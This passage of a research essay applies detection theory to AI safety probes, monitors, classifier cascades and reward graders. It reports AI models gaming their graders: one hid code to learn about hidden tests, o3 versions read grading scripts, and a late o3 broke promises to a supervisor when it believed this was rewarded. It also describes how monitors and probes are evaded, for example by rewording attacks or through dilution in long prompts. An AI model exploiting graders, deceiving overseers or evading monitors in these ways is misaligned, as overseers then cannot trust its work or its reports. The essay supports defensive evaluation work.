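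For comparison, language models rated how suspicious each step was, based on the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The table shows results from BashArena, a set of command-line tasks.

| Agent | Detector | ROC area | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 48% |
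| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 itself | 0.978 | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | Probe | 0.991 | 92% |

For the Qwen agent, the probe caught twice as many steps as Claude Haiku 5.5, although their areas differed by only 0.004. The Gaussian formula predicts detection rates of 72% for the probe and 68% for Haiku. The prediction is nearly right for the probe but twice Haiku's actual rate, because the area does not determine how many harmless inputs get extreme scores. Another monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an area of 0.937 on the same agent but no usable threshold at 1% false alarms. Too many harmless steps got the highest possible score, either from the monitor itself or because its provider blocked the request, which counted the same way.

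The probe in the table also uses how activations vary together across layers and words, so it is nonlinear. In a second set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, a group of linear probes on Kimi K3 caught 16% of steps at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the nonlinear probe caught 65%. The areas under the curve were 0.89 and 0.98, respectively.

These detection rates may be optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for testing. The 1% false alarm rate is also per step, and the Qwen agent's BashArena runs averaged 66 steps. If false alarms were independent, about half of the honest runs of that length would trigger at least one. But a monitor needs to catch only one step to expose a sabotaged run.

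A probe for deception can detect a false statement only if the model represents it as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified a business customer, a probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt identified a free-tier customer, for whom the model behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials at the same false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. The area under the ROC curve was still 0.75. The researchers suggest that when serving free-tier customers, the model may not "believe" it has a hidden goal. An auditor who tests the model in only one role could therefore miss a goal that appears in another.

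### Thresholds do not transfer between datasets

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests contain the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program) and another asks how to kill a person. The threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, another public set.

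At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sounded dangerous. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts, yet their ROC areas on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. An operator who checked only the ROC area after updating a model could miss a large rise in false alarms.

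An alarming tone is a spurious feature here. On XSTest, the probes had areas under the curve of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only the characters of the prompt. On OR-Bench, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64, so for some models the probe was hardly better.

To separate the effects of different changes, Mishra and colleagues rewrote 500 medical exam questions in several styles. Changing the style reduced the average area under the ROC curve from 0.775 to 0.68, while testing on new medical specialties reduced it by only 0.03. On two other collections of exam questions, the area fell by 0.12 and 0.21. By the Gaussian formula, d′ falls from about 1.1 to 0.7 with a new style and to 0.2 on the second collection. Rewriting the second collection's questions in the original format did not help, so they suspect that the way its wrong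 answers were written caused the drop. For one of the four language models, the best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles.

Because misuse is rare, nearly every alarm on ordinary traffic is false. An operator can therefore hold the false-alarm rate roughly constant by adjusting the threshold as traffic changes, much as a radar does when the noise level changes. But if attackers find a way to make harmful inputs score two standard deviations lower, the overall alarm rate hardly changes, and the operator needs new examples of attacks to notice the problem.

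### A short request in a long document

The move from short prompts to long ones was a large change of this kind for Google's probes. Training directly on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues mostly trained on short prompts and looked for probe designs that would also work on long ones. The table shows error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classified the prompts by reading their text. Short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long prompts typically have over 900,000.

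| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44% | 8% | 0% |
| Probe using the best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% |

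Detection theory explains this pattern. Suppose a harmful request raises the score at each of its 100 tokens by one standard deviation, and the noise is independent between tokens. Averaging the scores over a prompt of N tokens gives a d′ of 100/√N, which is 3.2 for 1,000 tokens and 0.1 for a million.

Taking the maximum over single tokens causes false alarms instead, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, the false-alarm rate is 1% on prompts of 1,000 tokens, but almost every prompt of a million tokens would trigger a false alarm.

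A window that fits the request raises d′ to 10, because averaging 100 tokens reduces the noise tenfold. A million-token prompt contains 10,000 separate windows of that length, so a 1% false-alarm rate for the whole prompt requires a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, far below 10. Like a matched filter, the ten-token window works because it averages over a stretch closer to the length of the signal and searches for the position where the signal is strongest.

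Deliberate evasion remained a problem. The window probe missed 42% of attacks that another language model had reworded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

### What a second stage adds

Radar engineers use two-stage detectors to combine tolerance with selectivity, and the same design saves money in language models. The first stage can be cheap to run and raise many false alarms if a better detector checks what it flags. How much the second stage improves accuracy depends on how much its errors differ from those of the first.

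If two detectors each have a d′ of 4 and the noise in their scores has correlation ρ, the average of their scores has a d′ of 4√(2/(1 + ρ)).

| Correlation between the detectors' noise | d′ of the average | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 87% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 82% |

Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude models have developed in this direction. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's responses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a system that judges each response together with its prompt. A linear probe reads activations from all the model's layers and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final score is a weighted sum that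 gives the probe 55% and the classifier 45%.

The researchers found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. As the formula predicts, combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. In a one-month trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The first version had refused 0.38% of traffic.

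People paid to attack the new system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew harmful, detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found 13 such weaknesses in an implementation of the older design, in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is lower, at 0.005 per thousand attempts instead of 0.019, but a single discovery is weak evidence. If attempts were independent, one discovery would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand. The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Experts outside the paid program found attacks on an intermediate version of the system that worked on all the target questions, although the paid participants had not.

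In Google's cascade, the probe decides clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though these error estimates were highly uncertain. Sending more cases to Flash than the best-performing share made the results worse.

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built a cascade from one probe. When its linear score is uncertain, the probe adds terms that multiply activations together. On some models, these terms raised accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt. But every stage uses the same activations, averaged over the prompt, so none can recover a short request that the averaging has diluted.

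All these cascades miss any attack that scores below the first-stage threshold, because it never reaches the second stage. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch attacks designed to evade the first stage.

### Text has no agreed attack budget

For images, researchers can limit the size of a perturbation and ask how accurate the best detector can be within that limit. Text has no comparable measure, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its purpose unchanged. Attackers exploit this by rewording requests to score lower while keeping their purpose. Without a limit on the change, the minimax detector and robust accuracy are not well defined.

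Text is also discrete. The shortest change in activations that crosses a linear probe's threshold points along the template, but an attacker can change activations only by changing words, and there may be no wording that produces this change. The √d gap between random and aligned changes therefore does not predict how many words an attacker must alter.

The amount of help an attacker loses by evading a detector could substitute for an attack budget. Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attack that evades the detector but leaves the model unable to answer well may do little harm. However, the difference between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

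FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, instead measures safeguards by the cost of finding an attack. In July 2026 it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four developers' models to compare their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

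| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks |

These figures apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful attacks tenfold. The tests also covered each developer's safeguards as a whole, including the model's training to refuse, so they do not show how much the classifiers or probes contributed. Unlike an ROC area, though, they measure how much work it takes to find inputs on which the safeguards fail.

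### Attackers who have to try many times

An attacker who does not know the template and sees only whether the system refuses usually has to learn by trial and error. Each attempt gives the operator more evidence, which can be combined across attempts as a radar combines the echoes of many pulses.

Suppose attackers have reduced the detection rate to 14%, as in the earlier example, but each needs 30 attempts to find an attack that works. If the results are independent, 94% of these attackers trigger at least two alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 0.04% of ordinary users trigger two or more in 30 requests. A detector that misses most individual attacks can therefore identify people who attack repeatedly.

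The calculation is less favorable for people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Google's window probe flagged 7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. At that rate, 63% of security professionals who asked 30 such questions would trigger two or more alarms. Attackers can also spread their attempts over several accounts, or search for weaknesses in a similar model that they run themselves. Limits on queries make an attack harder to develop, but they do not stop one that someone else has already published.

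### How to evaluate a safety detector

Evaluators should report the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the operator intends to use, with the threshold chosen on separate data. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless examples. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 of them, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.1%. The examples should include ordinary traffic and harmless requests that resemble attacks, and the report should give a separate false-alarm rate for each.

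Evaluations should also report a separate detection rate for each kind of attack, because an average can look good while one kind nearly always succeeds, as long prompts did against Google's averaging probe. Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the text shows how much the probe adds, but the comparison should include prompts from a source that neither detector was trained on.

A report on tests against deliberate attackers should state what the attackers knew about the detector, how many queries they made, how much time and money they spent, and whether their attacks had to leave the model useful. Evaluators testing a cascade should attack the whole system and record which stage each successful attack evaded, because improving the second stage cannot stop attacks that never reach it.

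## What happens when a system is optimized against a learned grader

Training can exploit a detector's errors even if nobody intends it to. Developers often train language models by scoring their outputs and reinforcing those that score well. The scores may come from a reward model (a network that has learned to predict which of two outputs people prefer) or from another automated grader, such as a set of tests for code. Either kind of grader is a detector of good outputs, and training searches for outputs that it scores highly. These include good outputs, but also bad ones that the grader overrates.

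### Picking the best of n outputs

The simplest search, best-of-n sampling, generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is

S = Q + E,

where Q is the output's true quality and E is the grader's error. Let both be Gaussian with mean 0, independent of each other, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. Quality and error then contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances, so outputs with score s have an average quality of s·σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²). The highest of n scores averages a_n√(σ_Q² + σ_E²), where a_n is the average maximum of n standard Gaussian variables. The chosen output's average quality is therefore

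a_n σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

For n = 1,000, a_n is 3.24. If both standard deviations are 1, the chosen output has an average score of 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. Selecting with a perfect grader would give an average quality of 3.2. Average quality still rises with n, so independent Gaussian error makes the search less efficient but never harmful.

### Rare but very large errors

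An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the grader makes an extra error of at least 10 on one output in a thousand. One in a hundred of these extra errors exceeds 100, and one in ten thousand exceeds 1,000. The table shows the approximate average quality of the chosen output.

| Number of outputs | Gaussian errors only | With rare large errors |
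|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

There is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 outputs has a large error in its score. That output gets the highest score, although its quality is typically no better than average.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens to average quality when one accepts only outputs that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. They prove that if the grader's errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, average quality eventually returns to its starting point. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

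Developers usually try to limit such failures by penalizing the trained model for moving away from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of producing an output to the original's. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 outputs.

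Kwa and colleagues show that a heavy tail can defeat this penalty. Suppose a model behaves like the original, except that with probability c/t it produces an output scoring above some large t. This adds at least about c to the average score, at a divergence of roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(score > t) ).

If the original scores have an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the divergence stays near c. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly, so a large enough t makes the divergence arbitrarily small. For example, if P(score > t) is 1/t², a model can add 10 to its average score by scoring above a million on one output in 100,000, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. With Gaussian scores of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50.

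The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Capping the score also prevents the problem, much as Huber's clipping limits the influence of outliers. In the example with rare large errors, if the grader treats all scores above 3 as equal and picks among them at random, the average quality at 1,000 outputs is 1.7 instead of 0.9, and adding more outputs doesn't change it.

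To see whether real graders' scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly Gaussian for text from a chat model but were ambiguous for random strings. The smaller model's scores for random strings also looked roughly Gaussian. These results are reassuring about ordinary outputs, but a sample of 16,000 texts from a chat model would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million.

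### Searches that follow a gradient

A search that follows the grader's gradient can produce errors that random sampling would rarely find. Suppose each output is a list of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the grader scores it by taking its dot product with a template of length 1. The best of 1,000 random outputs scores 3.2 on average. Moving an output a distance of 10 along the template, a tenth of the output's typical length, adds 10 to its score. The same kind of aligned perturbation fools image classifiers. Finding a score of 10 by random sampling would take about 10²³ outputs.

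Part of this gain would be real if true quality were also linear, but quality rarely keeps rising in the same direction. For example, a grader trained mostly on short answers may keep giving higher scores to longer ones, even though length improves answers only up to a point. If quality at distance L is αL − βL², it peaks at L = α/(2β) and then falls, while the score continues to rise.

Kwa and colleagues also ran a gradient-guided search for strings that the larger reward model would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only 0.019 in average score (the paper prints 0.026, which does not follow from its own figures). The same divergence would be enough to pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary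 outputs. In this test, the penalty would have made the exploit a poor way to raise the score, although a stronger search might find more natural text that scores as well or better.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that the grader scored highly, then samples from the changed model and repeats. The changes accumulate, so training can reach outputs that the original model would almost never have produced. This process does not require the grader's internal gradient.

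### How true quality rises and falls

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People's judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them and defined true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized a language model against these imperfect copies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed

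R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The first formula has the same shape as the example above, but Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because theory required them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling would do best with about 1,400 outputs. Larger reward models had a smaller β, meaning that one could optimize against them further before quality fell. A larger language model gained less from the process, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing the divergence during reinforcement learning only stopped the process earlier and gave no better quality at a given divergence, although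 this result may depend on the training settings.

Independent Gaussian error cannot explain the decline, because average quality would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Heavy-tailed error could also produce a decline, and these curves alone do not show which caused it.

The problem also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

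Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the highest achievable quality depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their theory, every output has an independent Gaussian quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the grader learns nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all outputs is relevant to a given prompt, the grader can at best find the best of about 2pM outputs, whose quality is roughly

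√(2 ln(2pM))

standard deviations above average. More optimization than the data can support brings no further gain and risks exploiting the grader's errors.

The measured peaks grew linearly with √(ln M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variance, ln M for 99.0% and √M for 80.3%, so the two logarithmic laws fitted almost equally well. For the larger reward models, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. It also fitted well after the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

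The implied returns to more data are poor. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The good fit is surprising because real reward models generalize from one output to similar ones, which the theory rules out. The study measured only peak quality, so it does not show how far quality falls past that point.

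### Models that take their grader into account

In the best-of-n calculation, errors are independent of quality because the outputs are generated without any information about the grader. Recent models often have some of this information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several reports of this. In tests by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from its training run searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of attempts on some tests.

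As a test for auditors, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained and released a model that exploits known biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. This shows that a model can learn such a strategy, but not how often one arises without deliberate training.

The main experiment by Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model favor its grader's preferences over those of OpenAI's leadership. They took four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If the first copy used double quotation marks more often than the second,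 the model was favoring the grader's preference.

Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, averaged over three such choices of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. The increase was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others. The versions' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

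| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The experiment shows what the late version does when it believes its grader has a certain flaw, not how common or how large such flaws are in real graders. The results also do not measure detector error, because a grader that gives higher scores to double quotation marks is not making a mistake, and the grader that rewards broken promises existed only in the documents.

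*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes seeking reward from exploiting a grader's flaws. A simple game-playing program can exploit a badly designed score without any concept of a grader. A model that seeks a high score may still solve a task honestly because it predicts that the grader would catch cheating.

The results cast doubt on the assumption that errors are independent of quality. A model that can predict what its grader will accept can exploit the grader's errors directly, like a jammer who knows the receiver's template. It is unclear how common this is. Meinke, who worked on the o3 experiment, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

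Differences in training might explain the disagreement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test this explanation.

### Can retraining keep up?

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that a model in training may exploit its grader faster than people can correct it. A common reply is that the grader only has to be accurate about the outputs the model currently produces. When training finds outputs that fool the grader, people can label them and retrain it. On this view, a fragile grader means more labeling and retraining, but it does not make training fail.

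How much more search it takes to find an overrated output after retraining depends on how far each correction generalizes. Suppose the grader badly overrates one output in a thousand, these outputs fall into 100 equally common kinds, and each correction stops the grader from overrating one kind. After 90 corrections, the top-rated of 1,000 outputs is badly overrated only about 10% of the time, down from 63%. If developers then choose from 10,000 outputs, the rate returns to 63%. If each correction fixed only the score of the exact output that people labeled, retraining would hardly help.

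Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of retraining divide the total distance d equally, and α and β stay the same in every round, the final quality is

k · (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. It does not change the part of the error that α reflects, such as independent noise. If each round stops at its own peak, k rounds bring k times the gain of one. This optimistic result assumes that each new grader is as accurate on the new outputs as the first was on the old ones. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they note that the formula must fail when the rounds become very short.

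Experiments on repeated repair have mostly used other kinds of detectors. The essay describes an attacker that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to repair KataGo by repeatedly training new attackers and retraining it against them. It learned to resist the attacks used in its training, but newly trained attackers still beat it, mostly with variants of the same strategy. Training image classifiers on attacked images also makes them much more robust but still leaves them vulnerable.

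This is good evidence that repairing a grader does not quickly make it able to withstand unlimited search. It is weaker evidence against the reply, which only requires the grader to keep up with a model that changes a little between rounds. I think retraining is likely to work while people can easily recognize bad outputs and label them often, but there is little reason to expect it to produce a grader that needs no further correction.

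Retraining also depends on the people who provide the labels. If they prefer an answer that only looks correct, the new grader learns their mistake, and further rounds reinforce it. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model that seeks reward may respond to a corrected grader by changing its beliefs about what the grader checks, without changing its goals.

One precaution is to return the model to an earlier version whenever people find that it has exploited the grader, then repeat the training with the corrected grader, so that the final model keeps nothing it learned from the exploit. This requires more training than continuing from the current model, and the amount of extra training would be a direct measure of how much the grader's fragility matters in practice.
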